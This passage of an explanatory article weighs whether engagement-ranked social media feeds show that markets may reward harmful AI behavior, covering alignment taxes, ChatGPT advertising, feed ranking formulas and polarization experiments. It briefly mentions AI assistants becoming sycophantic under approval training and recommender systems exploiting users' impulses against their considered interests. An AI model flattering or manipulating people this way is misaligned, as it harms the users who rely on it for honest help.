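# Engagement-ranked social media feeds as a precedent for how markets will treat harmful AI behavior

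## Why are social media feeds cited in arguments about AI and markets?

Social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X show each user a feed, a stream of posts or videos that software has chosen for that person. This software, called a recommender system, ranks items from a large pool, usually by predicting what the user will do with each one. Platforms have tuned these systems for engagement, which means measurable activity such as clicks, likes, comments, shares, watch time and return visits. Critics say these feeds damaged users and public life while the companies behind them grew rich. People now regularly cite this history in a newer dispute over whether customers will force AI companies to build systems that behave well.

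### The market-discipline argument

Optimists argue that companies mostly give customers what they want, and lose business to competitors when they don't. Nobody wants to pay for an assistant (a general-purpose AI chat system such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini) that invents its sources or deletes the client's files. So a developer whose systems misbehave should lose sales, and competition should push the whole industry toward good behavior, whatever the private values of the people running it. Careful proponents count law as a constraint alongside demand. They also concede that the argument weakens if one or two firms end up with most of the market, since unhappy customers then have nowhere to go.

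The more it costs companies to make AI behave well, the stronger the demand for good behavior has to be. AI researchers call this cost the alignment tax, and the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* defines it as the additional cost of making an AI system aligned, relative to an unaligned one. ("Aligned" means, roughly, that the system pursues the goals people want it to pursue. Which people is an important question discussed below.) Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes between getting companies to pay the tax and finding techniques that lower it.

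In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike describes three kinds of disadvantage that can come from aligning an AI system. The first, a performance tax, is a loss of ability at some task. The second, a development tax, covers researchers' time, computing and payments to the people who supply feedback. Leike's rough guess was that this tax for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, was 5 to 20% of what its predecessor GPT-3 had cost to develop. The third is delay. Alignment training took about nine months for GPT-3, and about three once the tools and data existed.

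A performance tax translates fairly directly into money. If an aligned model must write two answers and keep the better one to match an unaligned rival, it uses twice the computing power per question, a tax of 100%. Leike thought even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who reach a model through a programming interface can easily switch suppliers. His possible example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with tighter restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption. Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways, so the case is suggestive at most.

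But the tax can also be negative, and this is probably the optimists' best evidence. Human evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) to those of the plain GPT-3, which had 175 billion, because the smaller model had been trained to be helpful. Most of OpenAI's customers also preferred the InstructGPT models. Market discipline needs no special vigilance when good behavior sells like this, but it is harder to rely on when the better-behaved product earns less.

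In *Want to win the AGI race?* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a stronger claim about those hard cases. He argues that a company's ability to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, could become the main limit on its ability to release it. He expects the response to AGI to be clumsy and very intense, and compares it to covid, when the public was barely paying attention in February 2020 and America was in lockdown weeks later. He doubts that anyone would let a company deploy a system with, say, a 10% chance of destroying humanity.

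A commenter on the post replied that the market rewards only some safety work, because companies will fix problems that prevent sales, but more speculative dangers don't prevent them. The commenter added that a company that fixes only the first kind may mistake systems that appear safe for safe ones. Another commenter defended Aschenbrenner by pointing out that the argument relies on governments, the press and public campaigns as well as buyers. That seems right, but it makes the argument one about politics and gives little support to the hope that customers alone will make companies address the dangers.

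### The reply from precedent

Skeptics answer the optimists with an industry in which, as they see it, this discipline failed. Their argument has four premises:

1. Platforms tuned their feeds for engagement because revenue followed it.
2. The tuning caused harm.
3. Users and advertisers kept rewarding the platforms anyway.
4. AI companies tune and sell their assistants on similar signals.

People who cite social media feeds conclude that customers may reward harmful behavior in AI as well. Their argument fails if feeds did little harm, because the market then had nothing to punish. It also fails if people left because of the harm, since market discipline then worked, perhaps slowly. And if AI assistants make money in a very different way, the history of feeds is not a good precedent for them.

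Engagement raises revenue through advertising. A platform typically charges its users nothing and sells advertisers the space between posts. Its revenue is roughly the number of users, times the minutes each one spends, times the ads shown per minute, times the price per ad. Keeping people on the feed longer raises the minutes per user, and bringing them back the next day raises the number of users. Engagement also helps raise the price per ad, because clicks and pauses give the platform evidence of what each person responds to, and advertisers pay more for ads that work. Advertising brings in about 98% of revenue at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, according to a column in Advisor Perspectives (2026).

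This arrangement already weakens the optimistic argument, because advertisers pay for the feed and users do not. A user who dislikes the feed has no payment to withhold and can only spend less time on it.

Economists distinguish revealed preference, what a person's choices suggest they want, from stated preference, what the person says they want when asked. The distinction may help explain why people keep using something that harms them. Someone who scrolls until one in the morning has revealed a preference for scrolling, but may say at breakfast that they wish they had stopped at eleven. A recommender system that learns from behavior gets direct information only about the revealed preference. The stated preference isn't necessarily the true one, since people also say what sounds respectable, but a company that measures only behavior won't find out when the two differ.

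When the late-night choice does leave the person worse off, the harm is an internality, meaning one that people impose on their later selves and fail to weigh. An externality is a harm to someone outside the transaction, such as a citizen who never opens the app but lives in a country whose politics the app has made worse. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, use "externality" more broadly to include harm to consumers whom a system manipulates. The narrower definition is more useful here because the remedies differ. Better information or a time limit may help a user who scrolls too late, but neither gives a bystander any say.

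An example with invented numbers shows how both kinds of harm can go uncounted in a market. Suppose an hour of scrolling gives a user pleasure worth 10, but causes 8 in harm to the user through tiredness the next day and 3 in harm to other people. The total harm is 11, which is more than the pleasure. Late in the evening, though, the user gives the next day's tiredness half its proper weight and ignores the harm to others, so they weigh 10 against 4 and scroll. The company records an hour of engagement and sells the ads, and its accounts would look the same if the hour had left everyone better off.

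### Misaligned with whom?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has made the comparison, as have critics of AI companies. *The Gentle Singularity*, his June 2025 essay, proposes a path to widely available superintelligence that starts with solving the alignment problem, which he describes as getting AI systems to act toward what people collectively want over the long term. He adds in parentheses that "social media feeds are an example of misaligned AI". He says the algorithms are very good at keeping people scrolling and clearly capture their short-term preferences, but do so by exploiting something in the brain that overrides their long-term preference. Economists would call the problem Altman describes an internality.

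Whether feeds count as "misaligned" depends on whose interests are the standard. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a reply to the essay, observes that the feeds are clearly aligned to the companies that run them. If they are nonetheless misaligned, the standard must be the user's longer-term interests, and Mowshowitz notes that this leaves open how long a term to consider and how paternalistic to be. A user's interests can also differ from everyone else's. A feed could match a user's considered wishes perfectly and be so good that it keeps that person from making new friends, which might be against what people collectively want.

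Korinek and Balwit distinguish between direct alignment, in which a system pursues the goals of its operator (the company or person who runs it), and social alignment, in which it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In their example, a developer called Mark builds a recommender to maximize engagement on a social network and finds that it increases political polarization. If Mark didn't intend this and is dismayed, the failure is one of direct alignment, because he specified too narrow a goal and got a side effect. If he learns of the polarization and does not change course, the failure is one of social alignment, because the system is now doing what its operator is content for it to do.

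Only the second Mark is a precedent for the skeptics' argument, because his product works as intended. The first Mark has a technical problem and a reason to fix it, and a market might well help, since buyers and sellers both dislike a product that does what nobody intended. Mowshowitz argues that real feeds are like the second Mark's, since people know how to align them with users far better than they are now and know why companies don't.

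Social media feeds can teach only a limited amount about AI risk in general. Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected to Altman's use of them as an example. Lifland worries mainly that developers may be unable to align a superintelligent system with any goal at all, and feeds, whose software reliably serves a short-term goal, give the wrong impression of that problem. Jeffrey Ladish replied that aligning a system to a long-term goal is one instance of aligning it to some goal, so Altman's target was sound. Both can be right, because they are discussing different things. Feeds are evidence about what companies choose to build when they can steer their software tolerably well, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone can steer a much more capable system.

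### Advertising reaches the assistants

In February 2026, eight months after Altman's essay, OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years there working on safety policy and on how the company built and priced its models, resigned and explained why in a New York Times essay, accusing OpenAI of repeating Facebook's mistakes. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that Hitzig did not object to advertising itself and expected the first ads to follow the company's stated principles. Hitzig worried about later ads, because OpenAI was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". Facebook had also begun by promising users that they would control their data and vote on policies, but Hitzig said those promises did not last.

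OpenAI promised not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, which the Advisor Perspectives columnist thought would be the hardest of its pledges to keep. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, drew the same lesson from history and used it to promote its product. In *Claude is a space to think*, the company argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would create an incentive to increase how long people stay and how often they return, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. It adds that advertising incentives tend to expand once a product has them. Anthropic has an interest in making this argument, since it makes its money from subscriptions and business contracts and ran Super Bowl commercials mocking the idea of ads in AI chats, but the reasoning about incentives doesn't depend on who offers it.

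ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put its annualized revenue at $1 billion less than 200 days after launch, and presented ads as a way to keep a free version available to more than a billion weekly users. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers were using the system, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports the latest figures from OpenAI's finance chief, an annualized $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after a Cyber Monday spike that may not last.

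Even the higher figure for advertising revenue is under a tenth of the roughly $35 billion in total revenue that OpenAI projected for 2026, though the comparison is loose because it sets a recent pace against a full year. Advertising makes up nearly all of Meta's revenue. Advertising alone therefore gives weak support at present to the premise that companies sell assistants the way platforms sell feeds, though the support is stronger than it was a year ago. A fuller case also has to consider subscriptions and whether training on users' approval produces sycophancy, the habit of telling people what pleases them.

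### What one precedent can establish

*Analogy bank for AI safety*, a post on the EA Forum, describes the form of these arguments: B leads to C, A is sufficiently similar to B in the relevant ways, and therefore A leads to C. Here B is the engagement-ranked feed, A is the AI assistant, and C is a market that rewards harm. The difficulty is in the middle step, because no two things are alike in every way and whoever makes the argument has to say which similarities are relevant.

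Even without that step, the history of feeds can show that a competitive market does not always punish harmful products. It does so if feeds harmed people, and users and advertisers knew enough to object but stayed. Anyone who trusts AI companies because they believe markets always punish harm would then have to give up that belief or add conditions to it.

The case of feeds cannot show how likely the same outcome is for AI assistants, because it is only one case and people picked it because it went badly. Other precedents suggest the opposite. Volvo, for example, spent decades selling cars on their safety. The lesson from feeds applies to assistants to the extent that they share the conditions that let feeds do harm without being punished by the market, above all who pays and whether the person harmed can tell. Assistants vary a great deal on both. A firm that buys one to write software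 pays for it directly, finds the broken code within days and can cancel the contract. Someone who uses a free one for advice about a marriage may never learn that the advice was bad.

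## How does a feed ranked for engagement choose what people see?

The skeptics' first premise is that platforms tuned their feeds for engagement. Platforms do this tuning through a short formula that scores every post for every user, and through the experiments they use to decide what to change.

### From a pool of posts to a ranked list

Twitter's users write about 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The software therefore begins by narrowing the pool to a set of candidates. Twitter, now called X, has published much of its code. According to X's own overview, the candidates come from accounts the user follows and from a global collection of posts.

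A machine-learning model then predicts how likely this particular user is to take each of several actions on each candidate, such as liking it, replying, sharing it, lingering over it or blocking its author. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

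Some weights are negative: in a copy of X's documentation hosted by Mintlify, blocking, muting and reporting count against a post, so a post likely to provoke them ranks lower. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported that Facebook's similar system calculated a single score for each post whenever a user refreshed the feed, and could draw on more than 10,000 signals. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. It reports that the core of the platforms' ranking was typically a weighted sum of this kind, often with hundreds of further terms.

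Predicting how people will react to a post is a technical problem, but setting the weight of each reaction means choosing what to encourage. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* points out that X's latest documentation omits the weights, though Twitter disclosed some in 2023. At that time, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered counted as much as 75, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Other researchers say a reply counted as much as 27 likes, which is about half as much. The figures may differ because Twitter revised the weights, since the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* noted that the company had already updated the file once. With either figure, a post that started an argument could easily outrank one that people only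 liked.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the weights matter. Post A is a photo of a friend's new kitchen, and the model predicts a 0.10 probability that a user will like it and a 0.005 probability that they will comment. Post B is a complaint about immigration, and for the same user the model predicts a 0.04 probability of a like and a 0.02 probability of a comment.

| Scoring rule | Post A | Post B | Shown first |
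|---|---|---|---|
| Like × 1, comment × 1 | 0.105 | 0.060 | A |
| Like × 1, comment × 15 | 0.175 | 0.340 | B |
| Like × 1, comment × 15, "worth my time" × 0.6 | 0.535 | 0.520 | A |

The user and the posts are the same in the first two rows. The order flips once a comment counts for more than four likes. A weight of 15 is realistic, since Merrill and Oremus report that until 2020 Facebook counted even a comment consisting of a single full stop as 15 likes.

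The last row adds a prediction of what the user would say if asked whether the post was worth their time, 0.6 for the kitchen post and 0.3 for the complaint. Any weight above 0.55 on this term ranks the kitchen post first again. Platforms get these predictions by surveying a small random sample of users about particular posts and training a model to guess everyone else's answers. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already did this. But the guesses are poor. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers (1 would be perfect and 0 useless), so the gap between 0.6 and 0.3 in the example is probably wider than real predictions would show. Even a weak signal can help. When Facebook added a "worth your time" prediction to its ranking of political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

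### The company as a second optimizer

People at the company choose the weights and decide whether videos play automatically, how many notifications to send and where to put the buttons. They make many of these choices using A/B tests, which give random groups of users different versions of a product and compare a metric across the groups. A change that raises the metric often becomes permanent.

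Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform can pursue an objective. The lowest is the ranking formula. The second is launch tests, which typically run for one or two weeks and compare measures such as clicks, posts viewed and content quality. The third is team goals for the next six to twelve months, which teams measure against a "holdout" group of users who never received the new features. The highest is the numbers the whole company watches, such as daily users and revenue.

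A company could remove engagement from its ranking formula and still end up with a product that maximizes engagement, if it keeps whichever design changes increase time spent. Suppose its feed ranks posts only by accuracy. After a few hundred tests, the design will be very good at keeping people on the feed, even though nobody wrote that goal into the formula.

People use a platform more when its feed is ranked for engagement than when it is chronological. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed for three months, and the time those users spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and by 2022 they were seeing about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. These experiments compared a chronological feed with the platform's full ranking, which also includes quality filters and other factors,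 so engagement predictions may not explain the whole difference.

Short tests can mislead even a company that cares only about usage. Facebook once turned off some of the quality terms in its feed ranking, including penalties for clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. A company that went by a two-week test would probably have dropped the penalties.

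### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favor interaction with friends and family over passive viewing, which research had suggested was worse for well-being. He said he expected people to spend less time on the site. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found another motive in internal documents, which was that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

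Facebook called its new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or message earned 30, with multipliers that depended on how the two people knew each other. In tests that August, time spent had fallen as Zuckerberg predicted, but the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. So Facebook gave up some viewing time to get more participation, which many in the industry believe does more to bring people back.

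Publishers and politicians soon worked out what the new formula rewarded. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that a post listing things "almost all white people are guilty of saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while its articles on self-care and animals struggled. A Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried not to attack opponents so harshly, but that "you use what works". An outside report from 2019, cited by Nieman Lab (2021), found that the change had boosted articles on abortion, religion and guns.

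BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in complaining, and political parties may like having an algorithm to blame. Facebook's own measurements are mixed. Its data scientists concluded that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares, and many users they surveyed in the summer of 2018 felt that their feeds had got worse. But in an experiment that year, the new ranking raised the share of users reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being between those with and without the new ranking.

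Part of the conflict may arise because such experiments can't detect some effects of ranking. They compare users who have the new ranking with users who don't, but both groups see posts from the same publishers and parties. If a Polish party doubles its attacks in response to the ranking, both groups' feeds get nastier, so comparing them doesn't reveal the change.

One fix that Facebook's staff proposed was to remove a ranking term that boosted posts likely to attract comments and shares further down a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that weakening the term reduced false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook weakened it for civic and health posts. Anna Stepanov, a team leader, then took a broader version to Zuckerberg. By Stepanov's account, he was open to testing it, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook thus also used MSI, the metric that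 shaped the ranking, to decide which fixes could go ahead.

In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the divisive posts of 2018 look like a failure of direct alignment, since Facebook set too narrow a goal and got a side effect it seems not to have wanted. By April 2020 Zuckerberg had heard the evidence and would not accept a broad fix that materially reduced engagement, which is closer to a failure of social alignment. The skeptics' argument depends more on the 2020 episode than on the 2018 one.

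### The weight on anger

Facebook's emoji reactions are an unusually clear example because the company changed their weight in the ranking several times. From 2017, each of the five new reactions ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry") counted as five likes. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than tapping "like" and suggested a stronger response. It cut the value to four likes in 2018. In 2019, its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news, but managers rejected proposals to weight the emotions differently. In 2020, the company reduced all reactions to one and a half likes, and that September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two.

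Users then got less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content, according to the documents that Merrill and Oremus obtained, and their level of activity did not change. Employees had argued for three years about a trade-off between reducing such content and keeping users active, but there turned out to be no such trade-off for this one setting.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* accused the Post of misleading readers about this. According to Techdirt, engineers had to assign values to a set of new signals and reasonably gave more weight to those that expressed stronger feelings. The Post's headline does mention the five points for anger without saying that love got five too. The volumes also suggest that anger played a modest part in the feed as a whole. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion clicks on "love" and 63 billion likes. At five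 points each, the angry clicks would come to about 2 billion points, roughly 3% of what likes contributed. The angry clicks mattered because they were concentrated on bad posts, and their small total may be why Facebook measured no loss when it removed them.

The documents also describe plain engineering mistakes. An average post scored a few hundred, but scores had no upper limit and a few reached a billion. When Facebook's systems classified a post as harmful, they might halve its score, but a post with a billion points would still have half a billion and stay at the top of the feed.

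### What ranking adds

Critics often say that algorithms "amplify" divisive content. Amplification is extra exposure compared with a named baseline, and the choice of baseline can change whether content appears to be amplified or reduced. The most common baseline is a chronological feed of the accounts a user follows. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) describes how Twitter could measure against this baseline directly, because it kept nearly two million users off its recommender system for years. Outside researchers have to collect both the ranked and chronological feeds from volunteers.

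Ranked feeds sometimes show less bad content than chronological ones. In the 2020 experiments, users with chronological feeds saw 70% more posts from untrustworthy sources on Facebook and 20% more on Instagram. On Twitter, users with chronological feeds saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the ranked feeds in these studies also used quality signals, so the results are weak evidence about ranking by engagement alone. Workshop participants generally thought that engagement and quality conflicted, especially on politics and health.

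Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, used what users said they wanted as a second baseline. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. It recorded the first ten posts Twitter's ranking would have shown each user and hid those posts during collection. The researchers also retrieved the ten most recent posts from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated the roughly twenty posts in random order. For each post, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it. For political posts, they also rated the slant, any hostility to the other side, and how the post made them feel about each side.

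The team reported differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much posts ordinarily vary. Posts picked by the ranking expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger, which on a bell curve would move a post from the middle to about the 68th percentile. For political posts alone, the difference was 0.75. The ranked posts were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side (0.24 each), and readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading them (0.17). The researchers had expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry, since Twitter tests whether its ranking brings people back. Readers felt slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

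When people rated how much they wanted these posts, the ranked posts scored 0.06 higher overall than the chronological ones, but the political posts picked by the ranking scored 0.18 lower than the political posts in their chronological feed. These differences are small, but they suggest that Twitter's software was choosing political posts that people responded to and would rather not have seen. They don't support the idea that users dislike ranked feeds in general.

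Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the posts each person said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, but mostly because it had fewer posts from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common as before. Ranking by stated preference might make feeds more pleasant but also more one-sided. The researchers had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, so a larger pool might have included civil posts from opponents. When they broke ties in favor of less hostile posts, hostility fell greatly without increasing the share of posts from the reader's own side.

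The audit has other limits. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and it measured reactions only at single moments, so it doesn't show whether they last. The algorithm also influences the chronological baseline, because users follow accounts that the ranking has shown them and learn to write what it rewards.

Later work on X found a similar gap. According to Nature Asia, an experiment by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that the ranked feed carried more conservative and activist posts than the chronological one and gave less prominence to traditional news outlets. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their values, such as caring for others or respect for tradition, and used a language model to label the values expressed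 in their feeds. The accounts people followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), but the posts that X's ranking promoted from those accounts tended to conflict with them (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that arguing is responsible. People liked and reposted posts that fit their values, but the posts they replied to fit much less well, and for Democrats slightly opposed their values. If a formula favors replies, a user who keeps replying to disagree would be shown more posts to disagree with. This explanation is consistent with the formula's weights, but it rests on 961 actions by 149 people, and nobody has yet tested it by experiment.

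### A feedback loop in the laboratory

In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a small news site where each participant's actions changed the ranking the next participant saw. Participants saw ten articles about one event, two from each of five political positions, then picked one to read and said whether they would like or share it.

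In a preliminary study in 2025, 432 people saw a list of articles in random order. Each step up the list made an article about 9% more likely to get a click, which compounds to roughly twice as many clicks for the top article as for the bottom one. People preferred articles that matched their own views. Those with extreme views were more likely to like or share articles, at 47 to 50% compared with 30 to 40% for everyone else.

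The main experiment assigned each of 1,534 people to one of two systems. One ranked articles in a single list for everybody, using only clicks. The other kept separate lists for left, center and right, and gave an article 100 extra points whenever someone said they would like or share it. Under the second system, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist ones. People in the center behaved the same under both systems. On the list for right-leaning readers, articles from the far right rose from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2.

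The mechanism works even if nobody's taste for extreme news grows. The keenest participants push their favorites up the list, and milder participants click on what they find there. It is unclear how much of the 20% comes from rewarding engagement, because the experiment changed personalization at the same time. In the team's simulations, personalization had the larger effect, at least on how far apart left and right ended up. The reward of 100 points is also well above the 27 to 54 likes that an ordinary reply was reportedly worth on Twitter in 2023, though a reply that the post's author answered may have been worth about 150. The experiment measured clicks, not whether such feeds change what people believe.

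### Why more engagement can mean less value

Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 young Americans who wanted high-quality news but often engaged with lower-quality news. They excluded people whose preferences and behavior matched, so the interviews illustrate the mismatch but cannot show how common it is.

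Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how this gap can mislead even a company that only wants its users to be happy. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it. The guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been the right thing to do.

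The model splits the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and counts only the reflective self's gains and losses as the user's real interest. The user views items one after another. After each item, there is a probability *p*, called "moreishness", that the impulsive self goes straight on to the next without considering leaving. The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and *q* is the probability, after each item, that it still wants more. Each item also takes time that would be worth *W* to the user if spent on something else.

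A session then has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, each with a net value of *v* − *W*. After that the user would like to stop, but stays for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs *W* and gives nothing back. Adding the two parts gives:

average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

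Moreishness raises the length and lowers the value. The platform can observe only the length. Here are the results with invented numbers, where an item is worth 2 while the user wants it and the time it takes is worth 1:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More interesting | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
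| More moreish still | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 (user stays away) |

An A/B test on session length would rate the second and third feeds as almost equally successful, although one doubles the user's benefit and the other removes nine-tenths of it. In the last row, the average visit would leave the user worse off, so the reflective self stops opening the app and engagement drops from its highest level to zero. The paper calls this going "cold turkey". It also proves that if a platform can change only moreishness, the setting that maximizes engagement leaves the user with a value of exactly zero.

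Moreishness isn't always bad in the model. If the more moreish items are also more valuable, engagement and value rise together for a while before they diverge. So a platform can't solve the problem by making all its content less moreish. It needs information from outside the session, such as survey answers, to find out whether its more moreish content is also more valuable.

The model is less damning for markets than it may look. Its users can lose almost all the benefit of a feed, but on average they never end up worse off than if they had stayed away, because the reflective self estimates the harm correctly and stops visiting if the platform goes too far. The model can explain why users return to a feed that leaves them worse off only if we add the assumption that people underestimate how much the next session will harm them, as the late-night scroller did by giving tomorrow's tiredness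 half its proper weight. The model also covers only users, so it omits harm to people who never open the app.

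## Did engagement ranking make people more polarized or misinformed?

The skeptics' second premise is that tuning feeds for engagement caused harm. Much of the public alarm is about politics, where critics say engagement ranking has made people hate their opponents and believe false things. This charge combines three claims: ranking changes what people see, what they see changes how they think, and these individual changes add up to a more hostile or worse-informed society. People often cite evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another.

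Audits like the one by Milli and colleagues show how ranking changes what users see. Testing whether this changes their opinions requires a randomized experiment, in which some users get a different feed and everyone answers the same survey some weeks later. The effect of engagement ranking on society is much harder to test, because that requires comparing whole populations with and without it.

Most of the surveys measure affective polarization, which is dislike of people who support the opposing political side. Participants rate each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). In the United States, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades, as Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) note in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. The gap began widening well before ranked feeds existed,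 so feeds may have added to it but cannot have started it.

### Switching the ranking off

In 2020 Meta let outside academics run experiments on live Facebook and Instagram feeds. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reported the best known of them, the chronological-feed test described earlier. It ran from September 24 to December 23 with more than 20,000 consenting users on each platform. By the end, polarization and several other political attitudes did not differ measurably between users with the chronological feed and users with the normal ranking.

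This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that engagement ranking polarizes people, but switching to a chronological feed changed several things at once. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that the ranked feed contained less content from untrustworthy sources but more from sources that shared the user's politics. The switch therefore increased the first kind of content and reduced the second. If both kinds polarize people, the effects could have cancelled out.

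Cancellation is probably not the full explanation, though, because other teams in the collaboration changed one feature at a time. They removed reshared posts or reduced posts from like-minded sources, and also found no effect on polarization. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) describes another experiment, with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. The researchers removed political ads from the feeds of some of these users for the six weeks before the election, and again detected no effects.

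*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) challenged the chronological-feed study because Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking around the election to hold down false claims of voter fraud. For part of the study, the comparison group's feed therefore had less misinformation than usual. Using a separate dataset, the 2024 paper estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in that period. The original paper had not reported the changes. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the editor of Science that Facebook had disclosed them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

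The dispute matters most for the claim about exposure. Guess and colleagues had found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. If the emergency changes cut the ranked feed's share by 24% for the whole study and did nothing to the chronological feed, the gap without them would have been about 22%. The actual gap would probably have been larger, since the changes affected only a little more than half of the study period, but the two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently. Facebook's everyday ranking may well do less to keep out falsehoods than the paper implied.

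The emergency changes are a much weaker defense of the claim that untrustworthy posts change opinions, because people on the chronological feed saw more of these posts than the comparison group did and their attitudes still did not change.

The experiments may have been too small and short to settle the matter. In the Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Tom Cunningham, the first author of the workshop report on ranking, puts the effect of about six weeks of changed ranking on affective polarization at under 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a national rise of 1.1. Gains of 0.03 every six weeks would add up to 1.1 in less than five years if they never faded, but would never come close if each faded within weeks. Budak and colleagues say that effects on attitudes tend to decay quickly, which favors the second possibility. Cunningham concluded that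 the experiments could not test whether social media had contributed substantially to American polarization, though there were other reasons to doubt that it had.

### Changing which political posts people see

If only certain posts do the damage, switching to a chronological feed is an imprecise test, because it reorders every post. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; later version published in Science, 2025) reports an experiment that kept X's own ranking except for hostile political posts. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as animosity toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile. The extension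 pushed these posts far down the feed for one group and inserted extra ones for another. Each group had its own controls, whose feeds were left unchanged.

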